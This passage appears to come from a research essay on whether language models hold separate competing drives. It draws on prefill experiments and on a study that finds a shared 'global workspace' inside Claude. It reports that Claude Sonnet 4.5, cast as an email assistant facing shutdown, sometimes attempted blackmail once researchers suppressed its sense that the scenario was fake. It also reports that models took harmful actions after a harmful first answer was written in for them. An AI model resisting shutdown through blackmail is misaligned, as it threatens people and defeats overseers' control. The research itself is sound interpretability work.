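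In another test, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote the model's first answer for it and then asked it to act. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after a harmful answer and about 3% of the time after a refusal. The effect was nearly as strong when the model would rarely have given the inserted answer itself. If two drives compete in such a model, the one that determines the first answer may also determine what the model does next, at least when the next step is only to act on that answer.

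### Instructions, wording and lasting drives

A lasting drive should remain after researchers remove an instruction and change the wording. The roles in *Silent Arbitration* probably wouldn't survive removing the instruction, since nothing would lead a model to argue for the seller once the prompt stopped asking it to. The models' choices there mainly reflect how they obey conflicting instructions. Their leaning toward the buyer is a more promising sign of a drive, because the instructions didn't ask for it. The models took only the buyer's side in 48% of answers and only the seller's in 14%. If this leaning reflects a drive, it should also appear when a model helps settle a price without an assigned role.

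In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, the model's goal comes from the prompt and its reluctance to do harm comes from training, so the experiment mixes obedience with a trained tendency. It also fails the missed-gain test, since the model can keep its goal only by doing harm and no bargain would satisfy both preferences better.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to separate from a drive because, as conditional misalignment shows, a detail of wording can activate a whole pattern of behaviour. Researchers could check whether the change has a consistent direction. Suppose a model values free time more whenever a question mentions home. If a drive is responsible, unfamiliar descriptions of home should have the same effect, and the model should look for new ways to save time there. If the effect comes from particular words, it should disappear when they are removed.

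### A place where drives could meet

Drives in a model can bargain only if some mechanism brings their concerns together. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence of one that could. It draws on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised systems that work largely in isolation but can all read from a small shared channel. For every word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Together these patterns behave much like a shared workspace.

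Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in its model Claude, Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. If each kind of question used its own copy of the country, the edit would have changed at most one answer. Two drives that read from the same workspace would also share information, which should make it harder for them to miss a gain. When the researchers emptied the workspace, Claude lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, which a model would probably need to compare a price at work with one at home.

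But the workspace holds only a few dozen concepts at a time, and much of what Claude does bypasses it. While Claude was reading a Spanish passage, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A well-practised drive might also guide behaviour without its aims entering the workspace, even while the model is reasoning about a related subject.

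Some conflicts seem to reach the workspace. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered both an executive's affair and the executive's plan to shut it down. The workspace contained "blackmail" and "survival", but also "fake". The model never attempted blackmail normally, but sometimes did when the researchers suppressed "fake" and similar patterns. A unified agent might also act differently if it no longer believed the situation was staged, so this isn't clear evidence of two drives. In another case, researchers started Claude's reply with words that went against its preferences, and "BUT" appeared in the workspace. That looks more like a drive opposing the output while something else controls it, although this opposition alone doesn't show that the two could reach an agreement.

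Researchers could test this by adding a step to the proposed experiment with office and household tasks. While the model plans a week that includes both, they could check whether both of its prices for an hour enter the workspace and, if one is missing, insert it. If the model then settles on a single price, the two drives probably stayed separate because their prices had not been in the workspace together. If the model still uses two prices, shared access to the information was not enough to merge the drives.
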